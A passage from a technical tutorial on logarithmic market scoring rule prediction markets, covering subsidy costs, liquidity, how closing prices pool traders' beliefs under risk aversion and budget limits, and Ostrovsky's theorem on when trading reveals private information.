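The closing date has a large effect on the agency's loss. Suppose the agency must settle its staffing by February 1, when the price is 0.60. If it closes the market then, its expected loss is 2.01. If it leaves the market open until newspapers report an outbreak, traders will push the price from 0.60 to nearly 1 and collect up to another 51.08 for information the agency could have had for free. If the market stays open until everybody knows the answer, the agency loses almost the full 69.31 whether or not an outbreak occurs.

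Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, point out that worst-case bounds don't show at which prices or times the maker spends the subsidy. An LMSR maker spends it unevenly. If each new price is the true probability, a move from 0.50 to 0.51 costs the agency 0.02 on average, and a move from 0.95 to 0.96 costs 0.11. The paper shows that, for a broad class of models of how beliefs change over time, there is a pricing formula under which the maker loses money at the same rate, as a share of the pool's value, at every price. A sponsor would need to know which model fits its question, which is hard to know in advance.

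### One market against many scored forecasters

The agency could instead pay each epidemiologist directly by the logarithmic rule, measured from the same starting point of 0.50. Suppose it asks 20 of them, all say 0.80, and the outbreak comes. Each earns 47.00, so the agency pays 940. Its worst case is 20 × 69.31 = 1,386. In a market, the first epidemiologist to arrive moves the price to 0.80 and earns 47.00, and the other 19 have no reason to trade. The agency's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the opening and closing prices, so 20 forecasters cost no more than one who moves the price to the same probability.

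Paying forecasters separately costs more even when they disagree. Scoring Alice and Bob individually would cost the agency 65.23 in total if the outbreak came, compared with 18.23 in the market.

The agency could reduce the cost of separate scoring to the market's by cutting b to 5 for each of the 20 forecasters. However, an epidemiologist who could improve the forecast from 0.50 to 0.80 would then expect to earn 0.96 instead of 19.27. In the market, the whole reward is available to whoever moves the price first.

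In return, the agency gives up some information. When 19 of the 20 people do not trade, it cannot tell whether they agreed with the price or never looked at it. Scoring each person separately gives it 20 probabilities to compare and pool.

### Several outcomes and several questions

Suppose exactly one of ten flu strains will dominate next winter and the agency wants a probability for each. It could run one LMSR market with ten outcomes, or ten yes-or-no markets.

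| Design | Worst-case loss | With b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One market, ten outcomes at 0.10 | b ln 10 = 2.30b | 230.26 |
| Ten yes-or-no markets, each opening at 0.50 | 10b ln 2 = 6.93b | 693.15 |
| Ten yes-or-no markets, each opening at 0.10 | b ln 10 + 9b ln(1/0.9) = 3.25b | 325.08 |

Opening ten separate markets at 0.50 wastes money because the prices sum to 5, although exactly one strain will win. A trader who knows nothing about flu can move every price to 0.10. She then loses 160.94 on the winning strain and gains 58.78 on each of the other nine, so she makes about 368 whichever strain wins. The agency pays for this without learning anything about which strain is likely to win.

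Opening at 0.10 removes that free profit, but the separate markets still cost more because they pay for the same information more than once. When one strain's price rises to 0.90, traders collect a reward for pushing down the other nine prices, which would fall automatically in the joint market.

Running many order books can also require a lot of collateral. Zang and colleagues compare one LMSR with n order books that each require their own collateral. The books' total requirement grows in proportion to n, while the LMSR's grows with ln(n). An exchange that offsets positions across its books would need less collateral than this comparison implies.

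The result is different for events that can all happen. Three yes-or-no questions about rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday cost at most 3 × 69.31 = 207.94 in separate markets. A single LMSR market on all eight combinations of wet and dry days costs at most the same amount, 100 ln 8, and also gives estimates such as the chance of rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet. Hanson showed that if the sponsor opens at her beliefs and keeps b the same, the joint market's maximum expected cost is never higher than that of the separate markets. It is lower when the questions are related. For example, if the sponsor thinks rain has a 0.50 chance on each of two days and the days have a 0.80 chance of matching, the joint market costs at most 119.35 on average, against 138.63 for two separate markets.

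Exact LMSR pricing over many combinations is computationally intractable in general, but opening a separate small market for each combination that traders ask for means buying the same information repeatedly. Suppose two independent events have true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, and their own markets have already reached those prices. A new four-outcome market on the pair, with every combination starting at 0.25, would cost another 19.27 + 2.01 ≈ 21.29 on average to reach prices that anyone could get by multiplying the prices in the two existing markets.

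Moshrefi and colleagues measured this waste on parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen, from Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. They replayed the trades from 83 professional basketball games through two designs with b = 10. Separate LMSR markets for each combination lost $174,050 more than the markets on single events would have lost alone. Their own design, LOPMM, starts each combination's market from the share counts of the smaller markets inside it, so the maker pays only for what those markets do not already imply. LOPMM made $31 on the parlays and did better than the separate markets in 64 of the 83 games.

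The replay is good evidence that separate markets are wasteful, but weaker evidence of what LOPMM would cost in use, because the recorded traders could not respond to its prices. LOPMM's loss guarantees assume informed and honest traders, and Moshrefi and colleagues warn that a strategic trader might find a cycle of trades that repeatedly takes money from the operator.

### Liquidity for a given loss

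A sponsor would like a market that is cheap to subsidize and has a price that is hard to move. Chen and Pennock measure liquidity as the number of shares it takes to move the price by one unit, calculated from the slope of the price curve. In an LMSR market on a yes-or-no question, this is b / (p(1 − p)). With b = 100, it takes about 4 shares to move the price by one cent when the price is near 0.50, and about 11 when it is near 0.90.

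In the LMSR, the loss limit and the liquidity at every price are both proportional to b, so doubling the liquidity also doubles the loss limit. Abernethy and colleagues proved a similar result for every cost function of their type, showing that the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the market's minimum depth. Halving b to 50 would cut the agency's worst-case loss to 34.66, but it would also double the gap between the cost of buying one share at a price of 0.5 and the proceeds of selling one, from 0.0025 to 0.005.

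A different formula can move liquidity from one price range to another, but it cannot add liquidity everywhere without raising the worst-case loss. Chen and Pennock proved that if two different market makers have the same worst-case loss, and both use smooth formulas that treat all outcomes alike, neither is at least as liquid as the other at every price. For example, if two yes-or-no markets open at 0.50 and one is more liquid throughout, the price in the more liquid market rises more slowly as traders buy. That leaves a larger area between its price curve and 1, and therefore a larger worst-case loss.

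The table compares three formulas, each scaled so that the sponsor can lose at most 69.31. The third comes from a market maker that keeps its expected logarithmic utility constant.

| Price move | Shares, LMSR | Shares, quadratic rule | Shares, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 28.3 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 98.1 | 110.9 | 75.7 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 155.8 | 83.2 | 182.3 |
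| 0.95 to 0.99 | 165.1 | 22.2 | 396.5 |

The quadratic rule guarantees a minimum level of liquidity at every price with the smallest worst-case loss. To keep liquidity at or above 400 shares per unit of price, about 4 shares per cent, a sponsor must risk at least 50, which is the worst-case loss of the quadratic rule with b = 100. An LMSR market with the same minimum liquidity has a worst-case loss of 69.31. The extra 19.31 pays for more liquidity away from 0.50, which is useful if the sponsor expects the price to end near 0 or 1 and wants it to be hard to move once it is there.

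### Who pays, and why

A company or public agency that wants a forecast can budget for the subsidy as it would for a survey. The LMSR suits this purpose because the buyer knows the maximum cost in advance, and the actual cost depends on how much the forecast improved.

Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) argue in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* that subsidies make sense while a market's main purpose is not commercial, but become a real loss to minimise as markets grow out of the experimental stage. They built an alternative market maker that estimates the event's value from trades and narrows the gap between its buying and selling prices as its estimate becomes more certain. To compare it with the LMSR, they had people watch a point move randomly across a screen and trade in two markets at once, one on its horizontal movement and one on its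 vertical movement. At similar liquidity, the new market maker had steadier prices and a lower expected loss. However, it can lose more than the LMSR against traders who set out to exploit it, and it has no loss limit, which is a serious drawback for a sponsor with a fixed budget.

Fees recover part of the subsidy and can only reduce the maker's loss, so b ln(n) remains a safe limit. But they also keep the price from fully reflecting what traders believe. Suppose the agency keeps 2% of what each buyer pays. Alice, who believes the probability is 0.80, stops buying when the price reaches 0.784, because the fee raises her cost per share to 0.80. The agency collects 1.71 in fees from her, less than a tenth of what it expects to lose on her trade if her probability is right.

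Fees can cover the whole subsidy if people trade back and forth, because the maker's loss depends only on where the price starts and ends, while fee income grows with every purchase. With a 2% fee, purchases of about 3,400 would cover the worst-case loss of 69.31. A busy market on a popular question might reach that volume, but a market on a specialised question, where a sponsor most needs an automated market maker, probably won't.

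Outside investors can also put up the money. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) showed that cost-function markets are mathematically equivalent to the pools that exchange cryptocurrencies automatically. The logarithmic-utility formula in the table above, for example, is equivalent to the one used by Uniswap, a popular exchange of this kind. Investors called liquidity providers fund such pools, usually in return for fees.

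Providers would need a way to recover what they lose to informed traders. Zang and colleagues model a provider whose loss to people trading on news grows in proportion to the pool's liquidity. Later traders overpay by pushing the price past the level the news justifies, and the provider recovers some of its loss. Under the model's assumptions, there is an amount of liquidity at which the provider makes a profit. The trading data come from Polymarket, a large exchange that uses an order book, so the data show that some traders overpay but not that a pool would recover its losses. The largest commercial venues run order books, whose market makers can choose prices they expect to be profitable.

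### Turning a budget into a ceiling on b

A sponsor can work out the largest b it can afford in four steps.

1. Set the budget B, the most it is willing to lose through the market maker. Software, staff and payment costs come on top.
2. Choose the opening prices and find the lowest one, p_min.
3. Divide B by ln(1/p_min). With n equally likely outcomes, the divisor is ln(n).
4. If the budget has to cover several separate markets, add up their worst cases for each possible combination of results, take the largest total and divide B by that total per unit of b.

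With a budget of 500 and shares that pay 1, the ceilings, rounded down, are:

| Market | Worst-case loss per unit of b | Largest b |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, opening at 0.50 | 0.693 | 721 |
| Yes or no, opening at 0.20 | 1.609 | 310 |
| Yes or no, opening at 0.10 | 2.303 | 217 |
| Yes or no, opening at 0.01 | 4.605 | 108 |
| One market, ten outcomes at 0.10 | 2.303 | 217 |
| Ten yes-or-no markets on exclusive outcomes, each opening at 0.10 | 3.251 | 153 |

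These values of b are upper limits, and a smaller b may give a better forecast if few people will trade. If each share pays $10 instead of $1, every loss is ten times as large, so a budget of $500 allows only a tenth of the b shown.

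## Working out how the closing price weighs traders' beliefs

Suppose the outbreak market closes at 0.64. To use that number, the health agency needs to know how much each trader's opinion counted toward it. That depends on how much traders are willing to stake, how much money they have and sometimes the order in which they arrive. We assume here that each trader's belief stays fixed whatever the price does. Traders who learn from the price need a separate analysis.

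### When the price is one person's opinion

Risk-neutral, myopic traders with plenty of money move the price to their own beliefs. Alice therefore leaves it at 0.80 and Bob at 0.60, and the closing price depends only on who traded last. If a hundred epidemiologists who all believe the probability is 0.80 trade before Bob, the market still closes at 0.60. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* that a market of such traders does not meaningfully combine their beliefs.

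Letting people trade repeatedly does not help, because the price then swings back and forth between the traders' beliefs, as Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*. Each time Alice returns, she pays 69.31 for another 98.08 "yes" shares, and Bob then sells the same number. After ten more rounds, she would lose an extra 693 if there were no outbreak. Real traders stop long before that because they dislike large risks or run out of money, and those limits allow a price to reflect more than one opinion.

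### How risk aversion produces an average

The simplest model of a cautious trader gives her constant absolute risk aversion, so she dislikes a given gamble equally however rich she is. Her utility from wealth w is −exp(−aw), where a larger a means more caution and 1/a is her risk tolerance. With a = 0.01, she would pay up to 0.50 to avoid winning or losing 10 on a fair coin flip, and up to 43.38 to avoid winning or losing 100.

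Suppose she believes the event has probability p and holds z "yes" shares, with a negative z for shares sold short. She will be richer by z if the event happens, so an extra unit of money is worth less to her in that case, by a factor of exp(−az). At a price P, buying slightly more gains her 1 − P per share if the event happens and loses her P if it does not. She stops trading when the two balance:

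p × exp(−az) × (1 − P) = (1 − p) × P.

Taking logarithms gives her holding:

z = (log-odds of p − log-odds of P) / a.

The LMSR price formula gives the total number of shares that all traders must hold for the price to be P:

sum of z = b × (log-odds of P − log-odds of the opening price).

Setting the two totals equal and solving for P gives

closing log-odds = (b × opening log-odds + sum of (belief log-odds / a_i)) / (b + sum of 1/a_i).

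This is a logarithmic pool in which each trader's weight is her risk tolerance. The opening price enters as one more forecast, with weight b. Yu and colleagues explain that this is because an LMSR market maker sets prices exactly as a trader with this kind of utility would if her belief were the opening price and her risk tolerance were b.

Let Alice and Bob both have a = 0.01, so that each has a risk tolerance of 100. With b = 100 and an opening log-odds of 0, the closing log-odds are

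(100 × 0 + 100 × 1.386 + 100 × 0.405) / 300 = 0.597,

which is a price of 0.645. Alice ends up holding 78.90 shares and Bob is short 19.18.

Yu and colleagues proved that the price converges to this value in any trading order, provided that every trader can keep coming back. The order affects only the path:

| Price after | Alice goes first | Bob goes first |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | 0.667 | 0.551 |
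| Second trade | 0.634 | 0.689 |
| Third trade | 0.650 | 0.622 |
| Fourth trade | 0.642 | 0.656 |
| Many trades | 0.645 | 0.645 |

The swings shrink because traders already hold shares when they return. Abernethy and colleagues showed that a returning trader behaves like a newcomer whose log-odds are lower than her own by *a* for each share she holds. After her first trade, Alice holds 69.31 shares and acts as if she believed the probability was 0.667.

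If Alice and Bob traded only with each other, the terms with b would drop out of the formula. Alice would buy 49.04 shares from Bob, and the price would be 0.710, the same as the equal-weight logarithmic pool. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, first presented in 1997, derived this result for any number of traders. The price with the maker is 0.645 instead of 0.710 only because the maker's opening price of 0.50 has a third of the weight.

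Pennock and Wellman suggest that risk tolerance gives meaning to the "expert weights" that pooling methods usually take as given, because someone who stakes more shows more confidence. If Alice's risk tolerance were 300 instead of 100, the market would close at 0.714. However, a person may tolerate risk because she is rich or reckless, which doesn't make her a better forecaster.

The agency cannot work out individual beliefs from individual trades either. When Alice moves the price to 0.667, she could be a cautious trader who believes 0.80 or a risk-neutral one who believes 0.667. Karimi and Dimitrov proved in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”* that traders who are not risk-neutral never report their belief unless the price already equals it. In the markets they study, the largest possible gap between report and belief grows with liquidity.

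### When each trader comes only once

The formula assumes that traders keep returning until nobody wants to trade, but many people visit a market only once. Chakraborty and Das (2015) studied this case in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*. They proved that, for a broad class of market scoring rules and any risk-averse myopic traders, each trade leaves the price strictly between the old price and the trader's belief. After any number of trades, the price is therefore a pool of the opening price and the traders' beliefs. It stays within their range and rises if any one of them rises.

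The type of pool depends on the traders' attitude to risk. An LMSR market works as a logarithmic pool if and only if traders have constant absolute risk aversion. Such a trader moves the market's log-odds a fixed fraction of the way to her own, equal to her risk tolerance divided by the sum of her risk tolerance and b. Alice and Bob each move the log-odds halfway, so after one trade each, the price is 0.634 if Bob trades last and 0.689 if Alice does.

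Later traders count for more, because everyone who trades after you dilutes your contribution. Suppose ten traders each have a risk tolerance of 100. The weights in the final log-odds are:

| Weight of | b = 100, one visit each | b = 100, repeated visits | b = 1,000, one visit each | b = 1,000, repeated visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.386 | 0.500 |
| First trader | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
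| Last trader | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.050 |

Chakraborty and Das think it is reasonable to give later traders more weight, since more information usually becomes available over time. That holds for a market that stays open for months, but it makes less sense if ten colleagues trade on the same afternoon.

They also argue that, when traders' beliefs are independent draws from one distribution, the market's log-odds converge to the average belief as the number of traders grows. But their variance formula suggests that if everyone has the same risk tolerance and trades once, the variance of the closing log-odds levels off at a fixed share of the variance among traders. With b = 100 and a risk tolerance of 100, that share is one-third, so even after a thousand traders the closing log-odds vary as much as the average of three traders' beliefs. With b = 1,000, they vary as much as the average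 of 21 traders' beliefs.

A sponsor can reduce this noise by averaging the price over time. Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, simulated an LMSR market whose traders had each seen six flips of a biased coin. The price was far from its equilibrium after almost every trade, while the running average stayed close to the traders' mean belief. They then drew traders' beliefs from a survey that asked Americans how likely a candidate was to win each state. In a state where opinions varied widely around a mean of 0.26, the running average was a much better estimate of that mean than the latest price when b was 1. When b was 10, the latest price did better early in trading. Averaging helped much less in a state where most people's estimates were near 0.9. The simulated traders never received any news, but in a real market, an average that includes prices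 from before an important announcement could be badly out of date.

### Traders with limited money

Under constant absolute risk aversion, a trader with 10 to spend would make the same bets as one with 10,000. In practice, a trader's budget limits how far she can move the price. Suppose Alice can afford to lose 50. If she buys "yes" shares until she would lose 50 with no outbreak, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.697. If she instead sells until she would lose 50 in an outbreak, it falls to 0.303. A risk-neutral Alice would buy until the price reached 0.697, which is still below her belief.

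*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) proves that in an LMSR market, two risk-neutral traders with the same belief have the same effect on the price as one trader with their combined budget. A second trader who shares Alice's belief and can afford to lose 41.63 would therefore finish the move to 0.80. The property also holds across several independent questions that each have their own LMSR market, which is the usual commercial arrangement, but it can fail under the quadratic rule.

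Chakraborty and Das found the one type of risk-averse trader with whom an LMSR market works as a linear pool. If her budget is B, she moves the price a fraction 1 − exp(−B/b) of the way to her belief. With a budget of 50 and b = 100, Alice, who believes 0.80, covers 39% of the distance and leaves the price at 0.618. Her budget lets her reach any price from 0.303 to 0.697, and she goes 80% of the way up that range, matching her belief. This type of trader's utility function is odd because it depends on the market maker's b. When her budget is small compared with b, it resembles ordinary logarithmic utility, and Chakraborty and Das found that traders with logarithmic utility also produce something close to a linear pool in that case.

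### Working back to the traders' average

Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, proved that the price converges when risk-averse traders with limited budgets can return as often as they like. A returning trader always moves the price to somewhere between its current level and where she last left it, so the range of recent prices keeps narrowing. The limit lies within the range spanned by the traders' beliefs and the opening price.

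No formula based only on beliefs and budgets can give the exact limit, because it depends on the order of trading. In one of their examples, two traders with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.9 have budgets of 10 each, and the market opens at 0.6 with b = 10. The price settles at 0.59 if the pessimist goes first and at 0.58 if the optimist does. Sethi and Vaughan found that a simple average comes close:

closing price ≈ (worst-case loss × opening price + sum of (budget × belief)) / (worst-case loss + sum of budgets).

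The maker's worst-case loss acts as its budget. In the example it is 9.16, and the formula gives 0.566.

For Alice and Bob with 100 each, the worst-case loss is 69.31 and the formula gives

(69.31 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.60) / 269.31 = 0.649.

If the traders have logarithmic utility and Alice goes first, calculating their trades one by one gives a closing price of about 0.638. The agency knows the opening price and b, so if it also knows the traders' total budget, it can use the formula to estimate their average belief from the closing price. For a closing price of 0.638, the estimate is about 0.686, which is much closer to the true average of 0.70 than the closing price is.

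Sethi and Vaughan tested the formula by simulating 100 markets with b = 20. Each market had five traders with logarithmic utility, random beliefs and budgets between 10 and 20. The formula's estimate differed from the final price by 0.0086 on average, compared with 0.0226 for a budget-weighted average that left out the opening price. As the number of traders rose towards 50, the formula became more accurate and the opening price mattered less. The formula worked best when traders were about as cautious as logarithmic utility implies, or slightly more so.

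When the average belief was close to 0 or 1, the price tended to be more extreme than the average. Sethi and Vaughan suggest that this may help explain why markets have beaten unadjusted averages of forecasts, which are often too cautious. Their evidence comes from simulated traders.

Individual trades are a poor guide to beliefs in these markets. In another example, a trader who thinks the event has a 0.7 probability buys after a pessimist has pushed the price down. When the price recovers, she sells some of her shares to reduce her risk, even though the price is still below 0.7 and she hasn't changed her mind. The sponsor can infer from final positions only whether each trader's belief is above or below the price. Traders who end up holding "yes" shares believe the event is more likely than the price implies, but the one with the most shares may not be the most confident, because she may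 have bought early at a low price.

Yu and colleagues derived more accurate approximations for a wider range of markets. Their formula for traders with logarithmic utility in an LMSR market gives 0.636 for Alice and Bob. They also found that the order of trading can matter more than Sethi and Vaughan's example suggests. In a three-outcome market with two traders who were only slightly risk-averse, the price of one outcome settled at 0.383 or 0.346 depending on who traded first. With more cautious traders, the difference almost disappeared. They proved that the effect of order also vanishes as the number of traders grows, if traders arrive at random and their beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution. This is a reason to recruit more traders even if they know no more than the existing ones.

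For another family of traders, Yu and colleagues showed that the limit is a weighted power mean. This formula raises each probability for an outcome to some power, takes the weighted average of the results, applies the corresponding root, and rescales so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. A power of 1 gives the linear pool, and powers close to 0 approach the logarithmic pool. With equal weights on 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, the linear pool gives 0.633, a power of one-half gives 0.639 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.645. For beliefs this close, the weights matter more than the formula.

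### Manski's warning and the replies to it

These averages all depend on traders being cautious. If traders are risk-neutral but have limited money, the price can be far from their average belief. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 500 each and take turns trading in the outbreak market. Alice runs out of money on her seventh visit. Bob has staked less than half of his by then, so he moves the price back to 0.60 and it stays there. When the price is above 0.50, buyers stake more per share than sellers do, so their money runs out sooner.

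Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, reached his warning about market prices by studying traders like these in a market with no maker. If they are equally rich, the price equals the share of them whose belief is above it, so two very different crowds could produce a price of 0.70:

| Crowd | Price | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 70% believe 0.71, 30% believe 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
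| 70% believe 0.98, 30% believe 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

If the price is P, the mean belief can lie anywhere between P² and 2P − P². The price is the midpoint of this range. The range is widest at a price of 0.50, where the mean could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Yu and colleagues cite a result that, with an LMSR market maker, the price converges to the median belief of risk-neutral traders with limited budgets. The median also doesn't depend on how far beliefs lie from it on either side.

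In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) replied that the result depends on risk neutrality and on the spread of beliefs, and that the puzzle disappears with realistic levels of risk aversion and disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief. The gap widened when they doubled the spread of beliefs but stayed small at standard levels of risk aversion.

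*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a different objection. It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim the price predicts events well, which it could do without equalling the traders' average belief, and that Manski had not shown that another way of combining the same information would predict better. This is a good answer for a sponsor who only wants a forecast, but it does not help one who wants to know what its staff think on average.

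Staking everything is more plausible in a play-money market, where a trader who goes broke loses no real money. The sponsor of such a market should therefore be more careful about treating the price as an average opinion.

### When wealth moves to better forecasters

If traders carry their winnings from one question to the next, the weights change over time. The clearest case is a market without a maker in which everyone uses Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who described it in 1956. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, as the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model do. If she believes p and the price is P, she spends a fraction (p − P)/(1 − P) of her wealth on "yes" shares when p is above P, and a fraction (P − p)/P on "no" shares when it is below. In either case, her net purchase of "yes" shares is

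wealth × (p − P) / (P × (1 − P)).

The price settles at the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs because these purchases sum to zero only there. If Alice has 300 and Bob has 100, the price is 0.75.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that wealth in this market changes as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If a trader's probability is p and the price is P, the trader's wealth is multiplied by p/P if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − P) if it does not. Suppose Alice believes 0.8, Bob believes 0.6, and each starts with 100, so the price is 0.70. If the event happens, Alice has 114.29 and Bob has 85.71, and the price on the next similar question is 0.714. If it does not, Alice has 66.67 and Bob has 133.33, and the next price is 0.667. Each trader's share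 of the total wealth acts like a probability that the trader is right, starting at one-half and updated after every question.

No trader can own more than all the money, so the market's total logarithmic score can fall short of the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is her starting share of the wealth, however many questions the market covers. If 20 traders start with equal wealth, the limit is ln(20), or about 3.00. The limit holds even if the sponsor does not know in advance who the best forecaster is.

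The weights adjust slowly, though. If the true probability is always 0.80, Alice's share of the wealth will typically be about 71% after ten questions and 99% after fifty. If a sponsor has only a few questions, the weights will still mostly reflect how much money traders started with.

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) proves that when Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a constant probability, the trader with the best expected logarithmic score eventually holds all the money, and the price converges to her belief. If one trader believes 0.3, another believes 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6, the second trader ends up with all the weight and the price goes to 0.8. If the first trader had kept 40% of the money, the price would have equaled the true probability, since 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 =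 0.60.

They found that balance when traders bet less. A fractional Kelly bettor stakes a fixed fraction c of what a Kelly bettor would stake. Beygelzimer and colleagues had shown that she behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is c times her own plus (1 − c) times the price. In simulations of 100,000 bets with c = 0.01, both traders survived and the average price matched the true probability. Raising traders' risk aversion had the same effect.

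Small bets correct the price because each trader in effect bets on a probability just above or just below it. If the price rises above 0.6, the pessimist's effective belief is closer to the truth, so money flows to her and the price falls. If it drops below 0.6, money flows to the optimist and the price rises. Full Kelly bettors ignore the price when forming beliefs, so the more accurate of the two gains on the other at the same average rate whatever the price is, and the price does not tend to return to 0.6.

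Kets and colleagues proved only part of this and conjectured the rest from simulations. They also proved that small bets do not correct the price when two traders are both wrong in the same direction. If the true probability is 0.9 and the closer trader believes 0.8, that trader still ends up with all the money and the price goes to 0.8. A sponsor is unlikely to ask 100,000 similar questions of people who never change their minds, so the practical lesson is the direction of the effect. Large bets concentrate the weight on a few traders, while small bets preserve disagreement that can make the price more accurate.

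In an LMSR market that uses its own currency, the sponsor directly controls traders' budgets, which affect how much weight each trader's belief gets in the closing price. Sethi and Vaughan suggest giving everyone the same budget on each question to get roughly a simple average of beliefs, or letting budgets carry over so that successful forecasters gain weight. Carrying budgets over can go too far if traders are risk-neutral. Abernethy and colleagues showed that well-informed traders can expect their budgets to grow until money no longer limits them. Each can then move the price all the way to her own belief, so the closing price reflects only the belief of whoever traded last.

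## Checking whether trading reveals private information

The averages in the last section come from traders who never update their beliefs. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both start with a probability of 0.50, hold different evidence, and can learn from each other's trades. The price can then reach a probability that neither could have worked out alone, but in some markets it never does.

### Learning from a price

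Suppose Alice has seen hospital admissions and Bob has seen laboratory results. Admissions rise in 80% of outbreak years and 20% of other years. Laboratory results are high in 60% of outbreak years and 40% of other years. The two signals are independent given whether an outbreak occurs, and both traders know these percentages.

Alice sees rising admissions and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80. With flat admissions she would have moved it to 0.20, so Bob can tell from the price what she saw. His own results are high. He multiplies the odds, as in the first section, and moves the price to 0.857. If he had ignored her trade, as in the last section, he would have lowered it to 0.60.

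| Alice's report | Bob's report | Price after Alice | Price after Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | High | 0.80 | 0.857 |
| Rising | Low | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| Flat | High | 0.20 | 0.273 |
| Flat | Low | 0.20 | 0.143 |

In every row, the final price is the probability that one person holding both reports would give.

Bob needs to know how Alice's evidence overlaps with his, and how cautious she is, to combine the two correctly. If his laboratory samples came from the same patients her hospitals counted, multiplying the odds would count some evidence twice. If she is the cautious trader from the last section, who stops at 0.667, and Bob assumes she is risk-neutral, he will take 0.667 as her belief and stop at 0.75.

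### When nobody has a reason to trade

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. A security pays 1 if the coins differ. Whatever Alice sees, the chance that Bob's coin is different is one-half, so she leaves the price at 0.50. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have done the same if her coin had landed the other way, so he also leaves the price at 0.50. Their two observations together determine the payoff, but the price will stay at 0.50 however many turns they take.

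*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) builds a general condition from an equivalent example, which it takes from a 1982 paper by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis. A security is non-separable for a group of traders if, under some prior, every trader expects it to pay the same amount v, whatever she has privately seen, yet its actual payoff differs from v in some state that the prior allows. Otherwise the security is separable, and at any price that does not reflect its actual payoff, at least one trader has a private reason to trade.

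The coin market fails only because both coins are exactly fair. If Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice will move the price to 0.51 when she has tails and to 0.49 when she has heads. Bob can infer her coin from that one-cent move and push the price nearly to 0 or 1. But with b = 100, Alice's expected profit is 0.02, while Bob makes roughly 70. Few people would make that trade for 0.02, and even fewer would notice it if someone did. Ostrovsky points out that for almost any prior, a market scoring rule reveals the answer even with a non-separable security, as long as traders don't randomise their strategies. He leaves open what happens if they do.

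### Ostrovsky's theorem

Ostrovsky's theorem covers risk-neutral traders who share a prior and take turns under a market scoring rule, with no limit on the number of turns. Their combined information determines what the security pays, and they may plan ahead and mislead one another. Ostrovsky proved that if the security is separable, the price converges to the true payoff in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader gains by changing only her own. This holds for any prior, any opening price and any strictly proper scoring rule. If the security is non-separable, then for at least one prior there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to the true payoff.

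Imagine an outsider who knows the traders' strategies and watches the prices. Her beliefs must eventually settle, because new evidence should not, on average, move a rational belief in a predictable direction. Suppose they settle while she still thinks that two different payoffs are possible. Separability then means that some trader's private information gives him a profitable trade, and its expected profit does not shrink as the rounds go by. He could make this trade in any late round. If he never does, he is not maximising his profit, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

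*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) extends the result to markets with several securities and to traders who remain uncertain even after pooling everything they know. The price then converges to the expected payoff given the traders' combined information. The paper also proves that myopic traders reach this price in a finite number of rounds if and only if the securities are separable.

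The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the price converges, so the price could still be far off when the market closes. It also applies to every equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Ostrovsky lists existence as an open question for markets in which late trades count as much as early ones.

### A test for separability

Ostrovsky gives an equivalent test for separability that avoids checking every possible prior. For a yes-or-no security, the test assigns a number to each signal that each trader might see. The security is separable if some choice of numbers makes the sum across traders positive in every state where the security pays and negative in every state where it does not.

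For the coin security, let A_h and A_t be Alice's votes when she sees heads and tails, and B_h and B_t be Bob's. The totals must satisfy

A_h + B_t > 0 and A_t + B_h > 0, because the coins differ,

A_h + B_h < 0 and A_t + B_t < 0, because the coins match.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four votes must be positive, and adding those in the second line shows that it must be negative. No votes can satisfy both conditions, so the security is non-separable. A security that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. If heads count as 1 and tails as −2, two heads give 2, one head gives −1 and two tails give −4, so the sum is positive only when the security pays.

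Two large families of securities are always separable. Securities in the first family pay according to a ranking of the traders' signals, such as the lowest, the highest or the median. This family includes any security that pays in exactly one combination of signals, like the one on two heads. Securities in the second family have a payoff that rises with a sum of the traders' signals. For example, if four regional officers each know the case count in their own region, a security that pays when the national total exceeds 10,000 is separable. A security that pays when two pieces of information match may not be separable.

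### Adding securities

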